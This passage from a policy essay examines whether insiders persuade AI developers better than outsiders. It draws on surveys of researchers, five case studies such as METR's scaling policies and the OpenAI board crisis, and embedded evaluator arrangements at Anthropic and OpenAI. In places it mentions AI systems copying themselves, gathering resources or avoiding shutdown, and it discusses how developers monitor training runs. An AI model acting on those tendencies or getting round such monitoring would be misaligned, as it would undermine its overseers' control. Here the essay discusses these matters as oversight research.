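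Criticism from insiders can also hurt more. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* describes an earlier experiment in which people reacted more emotionally and defensively to a mostly negative evaluation from their own group than to one from another group. The evaluation was of the participants themselves, not their group. This distinction matters for safety testing because an engineer may hear "our industry tests too little" as criticism of the group but "your test was too short" as personal criticism. A colleague may be the right person to make the first criticism but risk a defensive reaction by making the second.

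### What AI researchers thought of safety arguments

Nearly all of the psychological evidence above comes from students and members of the public reading about nations, universities or races. There is much less direct evidence on AI researchers, and most of it predates the current wave of public concern.

In 2022 Vael Gates, who studied how AI researchers see the risks of advanced AI, ran a pilot study with a colleague on introductions to AI safety. Twenty-eight researchers who had published at major machine-learning conferences rated each introduction on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

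Participants generally preferred technical material by machine-learning researchers. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, was the most popular. More philosophical arguments by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who both worked for a grant-making organisation, were the least popular, although people already worried about AI tended to like them. Participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers, and they disliked speculation and a focus on fear.

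The introductions differed in several ways besides who wrote them, so the results don't show that AI researchers are more easily persuaded by one of their own. Machine-learning researchers tend to write technically and to use evidence from existing systems, so readers who like that style will prefer their work even with the names removed. Steinhardt also said little in his posts about AI causing human extinction. This gave readers less to disagree with, which usually leads to more agreement whoever the writer is.

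Two other ratings don't fit well with the idea that insiders are more persuasive. A talk by Gates, who wasn't an AI researcher, was among the favourites and did better than a piece by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who co-wrote one of the field's main textbooks. The participants knew that Gates was running the survey, which may have raised the talk's rating, although they seemed happy to criticise. With only 28 participants, small differences in the ranking may also be due to chance.

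Gates had also interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, 92 of whom came from lists of submissions to two major conferences. In one-to-one conversations, Gates presented arguments for AI risk and asked for their objections. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

These figures are impressive for a single conversation, particularly one with an outsider. They suggest that an outsider who asks questions and listens may avoid much of the hostility that an outside critic meets. Participants in the psychology experiments could not reply to the critic in person, whereas the researchers Gates interviewed did much of the talking.

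But there was no comparison group, and AI was advancing quickly in 2022, so some of the researchers might have changed their views that year without an interview. People may also overstate a conversation's effect when the interviewer is the one asking about it. If 10% of similar researchers would have done something new at work anyway, the interviews could account for only a third of the 15%. The new actions could also have been minor, such as reading a paper. The interviews don't show whether an AI researcher would have been more persuasive than Gates.

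### A newer survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, about two-thirds of them academics, on how well they knew some basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. The figure was 23% for scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people.

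People who knew AI safety concepts tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

If that is right, whether somebody explains the ideas may matter more than who does it. But worry could also lead people to read about safety. The sample included some professional safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey, and they would naturally be worried and well read. The link was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated.

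Field also tested whether reading an argument would change people's minds. He randomly assigned each person one of four passages and asked about their beliefs before and after they read it. One passage was by Russell, and another, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, described dramatic progress in the near future. The third was an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction.

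Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but none of the passages changed beliefs by a statistically significant amount. Several people objected to the reasoning rather than the author. One complained that a reading had extrapolated "naively from a graph/set of datapoints", an objection that would presumably apply even if an AI researcher had written it.

The survey was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people reached the final third of the questions, or about 22 for each passage. A simple comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, near the middle of the usual range for questionnaires and far above the 0.27 for behaviour. Comparing each person's answers before and after helps somewhat, but the survey could still have missed a modest advantage for one author. And because the passages made different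 arguments, even a clear advantage for one passage wouldn't have shown whether its author or its argument was responsible.

The 10% response rate is another reason for caution. Field emailed 1,090 people, and those who ignored a survey on AI safety may be the hardest to persuade.

The survey also raises the question of whom AI researchers consider one of their own. Field found two loose camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as something more like an agent with its own aims. A safety researcher at Anthropic may seem like a colleague to the second camp but an outsider to the first, despite having the same training as both. Tan describes research in which outsiders met less defensiveness when they said "we" and appealed to a larger group that included both sides. A safety researcher might therefore be more persuasive saying "we engineers" than "we in AI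 safety".

All of these results are getting old. In early 2022, many of the researchers Gates interviewed thought that AI as capable as people was more than 50 years away, and about a fifth said it would never arrive. By July 2026, more than 1,200 AI company staff had signed a statement on slowing AI development. Basic ideas about AI risk are probably much better known now, so explaining them should achieve less than it did in 2022, and a messenger has to persuade people who have already heard the argument and kept working on AI.

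### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A good test would give AI researchers the same text under different authors' names. For example, an engineer at a frontier developer and a campaigner could jointly write a two-page case for reporting near misses. The experimenters could show half of the readers only the engineer's name and biography, and the other half only the campaigner's. Both versions would be true, if incomplete, so the experimenters would not need to invent an author, as the psychology experiments usually did. Any difference beyond chance in how far the text persuaded each half would have to come from which author they were shown.

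The experimenters could learn more by adding a version of the text with a weaker argument. If Esposo and colleagues' result holds for AI researchers, the stronger argument should be more persuasive than the weaker one when it comes from the engineer, but not when it comes from the campaigner. It should be more persuasive from both if researchers care about evidence as much as they say they do.

Studies should also measure, at a minimum, what readers think of the author's motives, whether they agree, and what they do later. Asking only about the author would probably make insiders look more persuasive than they are. Behaviour would be best measured without relying on readers' memory or honesty, for example by recording whether, over the next six months, they sign up for training on incident reporting or file a report through a channel that counts reports.

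Such a study would need to be much larger than any so far. It would need about 430 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.27 standard deviations, which means emailing about 4,300 people at Field's response rate. If the insider raised the share of readers who took some action from 15% to 20%, detecting the difference would take about 1,800 participants and 18,000 emails. Frontier developers don't employ enough researchers for this, so most participants would have to come from universities and smaller companies.

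The people an experiment can reach are therefore different from the people who decide how long a developer tests its models. A colleague may persuade an engineer whose manager still wants to release the model on Friday. The experiment could get closer to real decisions by recruiting whole teams, giving each team one version of the text, and counting how many add a test or report a near miss. Companies would have to agree to take part, and the ones that did would probably already be the most open to persuasion.

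## When do go-betweens from inside the AI community succeed, and when do they fail?

Until somebody runs that experiment, the best evidence comes from real attempts at persuasion. A go-between carries a request to a community that already accepts them as a member. The table compares five attempts. Most of the messengers had good standing with the people they hoped to persuade, so standing can't explain why some got much further than others.

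| Attempt | Standing with the audience | Cost of the request | Other loyalties the audience suspected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR asks developers for safety frameworks, 2023 | High; its founders came from OpenAI | Low at first, possibly very high later | Few, among developers | Frameworks spread, but developers later weakened the costliest promise |
| Concordia AI and senior scientists take safety to Chinese developers, 2023–2025 | High | Low | Foreign interests, though a Chinese messenger reduces this | A joint pledge and one detailed framework |
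| Venture capitalists ask their own profession to sign a pledge, November 2023 | High | Low for investors, higher for start-ups | Government and big AI companies | About 35 firms signed; others attacked it |
| OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman, November 2023 | Mixed | Very high for staff | Effective altruism, a philanthropic movement | Altman returned within five days |
| AI researchers back California's SB 1047, 2024 | High, but so was their opponents' | High for the biggest developers | Effective altruism; firms that sell safety tests | Legislators passed it and the governor vetoed it |

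### METR and the first frameworks

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Beth Barnes, who led the team, had also worked at OpenAI. In early 2023 the team tested GPT-4 and Claude before release to see whether the models could gather resources and copy themselves. Developers therefore knew the team and its work before it asked them for anything bigger.

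The bigger request was for a "responsible scaling policy", the original form of the safety framework. According to its *Responsible scaling practices*, ARC Evals had been consulting several parties about such policies. Anthropic published its policy a week before METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general idea.

Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework that inspired its own and for help with tests of whether models can act autonomously. Companies like to thank respected nonprofits, but this credit is unusually specific and is better evidence of influence than publication dates alone.

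The request was also easy to accept. ARC Evals wanted policies that "aren't unduly burdensome" and that let development continue while it was safe. A developer that agreed in 2023 had to pay for tests straight away, but would have to stop only if its safeguards became inadequate for a future model. As that point approached, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and other leading developers weakened theirs. METR's good standing helped get the promise written down but wasn't enough to preserve it once it became expensive to keep.

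METR also drew criticism from some safety advocates. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* objects to the word "responsible" and offers "Conditional Pause Commitments" as one alternative. It quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, complaining that people were confusing Anthropic's actual policy with ARC Evals' ideal of one. A trusted go-between can also reassure the public unintentionally, just by being involved with companies. Some people assumed that METR was checking up on the companies, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* had to explain that METR hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

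### Scientists and developers in China

An American campaigner who asks a Chinese company to test more carefully may seem to be trying to slow China down. Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, is less likely to raise that suspicion. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, address it by bringing together senior scientists from China and the West. Their conveners include Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, whose students at Tsinghua University have founded several Chinese AI companies. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval.

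That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, pledged to test their models by attacking them and to set up safety teams. The order of events fits the idea that the scientists persuaded them. But the industry alliance behind the pledge has close ties to a research academy under China's industry ministry, and companies that wanted to stay on good terms with the ministry had reason to sign regardless of what Yao and Bengio thought. The Seoul commitments, seven months earlier, had also given the alliance a template.

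Concordia AI can take more direct credit for a framework it published in July 2025 with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, which sets thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A state-backed institute has less to lose from a month's delay than a company selling a chatbot, so its agreement doesn't show that commercial developers would accept the same limits. The go-betweens' visible success has been with pledges and documents. A year after the framework was published, Chinese developers still got only a D- or an F in the AI Safety Index, although they may tell their regulators more than they publish.

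### The venture capitalists' pledge

In November 2023, about 35 venture capital firms endorsed voluntary commitments on responsible AI drawn up by the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs. Hemant Taneja, head of the investment firm General Catalyst, promoted the commitments, and the US Commerce Department welcomed them. The signers agreed to encourage the start-ups they funded to forecast risks, test their products and be open about the results.

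Other investors and founders attacked the pledge online almost at once. They argued that it would burden small companies, help large ones that could afford compliance staff, and make regulation easier to introduce. Research on the intergroup sensitivity effect might have suggested a mild reception, since the request came from fellow investors.

The objection about burdens had some force because the founders and other shareholders would pay most of the cost. If a fund owns 10% of a start-up that spends $200,000 on extra testing, the fund bears $20,000 of the cost through its shares, and the founders and other shareholders bear $180,000. The fund also gets most of the publicity for being responsible, so the founders had more reason to be annoyed than the size of the request suggests.

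President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two weeks earlier, so the Commerce Department's support made the pledge look like part of a government programme. Taneja was still an insider, but some of his audience now thought he was speaking for the government.

Dozens of firms signed the pledge, so it wasn't a complete failure, but it is unknown whether the start-ups they fund tested more carefully as a result.

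### Five days at OpenAI

Three days after that pledge, four of OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and the board said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, who had as much standing with the staff as almost anyone. The other three didn't work at the company. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for much of the research on AI safety.

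The board asked the staff to accept a decision that put their upcoming share sale in doubt, and gave them no example of what Altman had done. The sale price valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed their letter and said he regretted his part in the decision. Altman was back within five days.

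The board's explanation was incomplete, so people guessed at its motive, and many decided that effective altruists had tried to stop a successful company because they were afraid of AI. A law firm hired by OpenAI later concluded that Altman's removal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the breakdown in trust and the safety concerns may not be entirely separate. But people also blamed safety advocates who had nothing to do with the decision.

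The case is a poor test of persuasion because the board used its legal power instead of trying to persuade anyone. It does show that a founder's standing may count for little when staff have a lot of money at stake and aren't told the reasons for a decision.

### Experts on both sides of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and hire auditors. The state could have sued developers whose models caused serious harm.

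Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, but they disagreed about SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Hinton and Bengio supported it. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, two other leading researchers. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

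Politicians who can't judge the technical arguments can follow the experts when nearly all of them agree, but must choose between them on other grounds when they split. Both sides of the debate over the bill suggested such grounds. Critics pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, had helped to found a company that tested AI for safety and might gain from compulsory audits. Hendrycks gave up his stake. Supporters noted that LeCun worked for Meta and that investors opposed to the bill had backed Li's start-up. Opponents also linked the bill to effective altruism, and the events at OpenAI had made that link easier to draw.

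The supporters persuaded both houses of the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked Li and two other scholars to advise on what to do instead. Their report recommended more transparency, and Newsom signed SB 53 about three months later. Because Li had opposed the stricter bill, her involvement may have made the milder law look safer to support, much as unlikely adopters made partner benefits look safer at American companies. But SB 53 also required far less of developers, which might have been enough to get it passed whoever had advised the governor.

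### Evaluators move in

By 2026 METR was asking to see how developers trained, tested and used their models internally, a more intrusive request than asking them to publish a policy. Developers gave it more access each year. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers shared their most capable internal models, along with the raw text of the models' reasoning.

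From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they were the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Their work began a month before Amodei publicly promised employee-like access.

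Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the formal arrangement in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

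The table compares three of these agreements. The terms for METR come from Sizov's Ukrainian report *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026). The terms for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The terms for Transluce come from its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

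| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What the evaluator publishes | Its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Two reports | One report, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the developer can have removed | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
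| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's other two agreements are quite different from each other. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the Goodfire agreement looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

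Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-like access, but Transluce describes its access as "not comparable." Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

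Familiarity probably helped these evaluators get access, since Apollo and METR had both worked with OpenAI before. But all of this happened after a summer of security incidents, and the White House accord had committed both companies to outside auditors. A developer that has to give somebody access will tend to choose people it knows, so familiarity may explain which evaluators got access better than it explains why any did.

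### What closeness buys

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing a model also won't reveal risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

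METR's stay at Anthropic led to a disagreement that an outsider could hardly have started. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two and aAfigure above two described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

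Access has also led OpenAI to change a practice. In October 2026 METR reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when outside researchers began testing its systems. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models.

An evaluator with inside access could be friendly enough to a developer to withhold some findings and still tell the public more than an outsider would. Suppose a developer has ten hidden safety problems. An outsider finds two and publishes both, while the inside evaluator finds eight. The public learns more from the inside evaluator as long as it publishes at least three, and the developer can fix all eight. But readers may assume that someone with so much access found nearly everything, and if the evaluator publishes only three problems, they will think the company is much safer than it is.

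### What closeness costs

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also points to METR's small size, its free use of models, and a $10 million grant from a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation. Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former head now works there. Unlike a bank regulator, METR can't punish anyone, and Anthropic can ask it to leave.

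Gyges goes too far in calling Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners a malicious lie, since Anthropic didn't hide who METR was. But METR does have conflicts of interest. Money is less of a worry than it might be, because METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months and doesn't need fees from developers. METR would find it harder to replace its friendships with people at those companies and its access to them.

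Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. That disagreement is limited evidence against the charge of dependence, because METR still accepted Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. A harder test would be a finding that obliged Anthropic to delay a model.

Redactions are a more immediate problem. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November report, a broader right than the one it had described in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

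Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned against this in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can spot evaluators who are too friendly to developers. This remedy works least well when secrecy is important, because the evidence that would prove an evaluator's independence may also be the most useful to a developer's rivals.

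OpenAI's terms limit candour in a different way. Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, although Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). An employee who remembers that might well decide not to ask for permission to share bad news.

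Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose protections that other industries already use. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to having the audited company pay. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would have to follow these rules but would also gain from a bigger market for audits. Even good rules wouldn't make companies act on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on a company's decisions.

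### What safety researchers regret

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 what mistakes their movement had made. They didn't agree on any one mistake, but the most common complaints included relying on overly theoretical arguments, being too insular, putting people off with extreme views, and supporting the leading AI companies in ways that fed the race between them.

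The last complaint is in tension with the others. The movement can seem less strange to engineers by getting closer to the companies, but some of its own members regret that closeness. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes one expert, Daniel Filan of METR, as saying that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Another, Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said that outsiders find it hard to trust a group's stated motives when it looks like it is deliberately pursuing power.

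Both remarks suggest that a go-between has two audiences. Voters and legislators may distrust a former OpenAI researcher because of the same experience that makes the researcher credible at OpenAI. Transformer argues that the movement should therefore recruit many more ordinary people who worry about jobs and children. The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a popular movement could lose sight of catastrophic risks and damage the experts' credibility.

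McLean's interviews are more useful for identifying possible mistakes than for showing which ones mattered. Everyone interviewed already took the risk of catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, so none of them could say from experience what had put off a sceptical engineer. McLean also warns that the sample may not represent the movement.

### Which conditions fit the cases?

Standing seems to help a go-between get a hearing, but Sutskever and Taneja failed despite having it. The size of the burden a request imposes separates the successes from the failures better. METR and Concordia AI asked for documents that slowed nobody down at the time, while OpenAI's staff stood to lose a fortune. The investors' pledge is the exception, unless the burden that matters is the one it would have put on start-ups. Go-betweens may therefore do best when the people they ask to agree are also the ones who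 will bear the burden, and when that burden is small.

Suspicion of other loyalties fits the outcomes even better, since it was strongest in the three cases that went badly. But it is also the least reliable explanation of these conditions, because people who dislike a request tend to look for a hidden motive behind it. The suspicion may have been more a result of the failure than a cause. The board's silence probably increased the suspicion, because a specific accusation against Altman would have given the staff something to judge other than the directors' connections.

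Five cases can't establish any of this. If a coin toss decided whether each case had a given characteristic, that characteristic would still match all five outcomes one time in 32. Checking ten unrelated characteristics would give about a 27% chance of finding at least one perfect match. The cases also affected one another, since the label that stuck to safety advocates after the OpenAI crisis came up again in the fight over SB 1047. And people remember these five because something public happened. If a researcher asked a friend at a developer for a longer test and the friend politely refused, there would be no public record of it.

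The 2026 arrangements can provide a better test because the same evaluators will assess the same companies repeatedly. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused during the pilot. If OpenAI grants those requests in the second round without pressure from a new law or scandal, familiarity with the evaluator will have led it to make a difficult concession.
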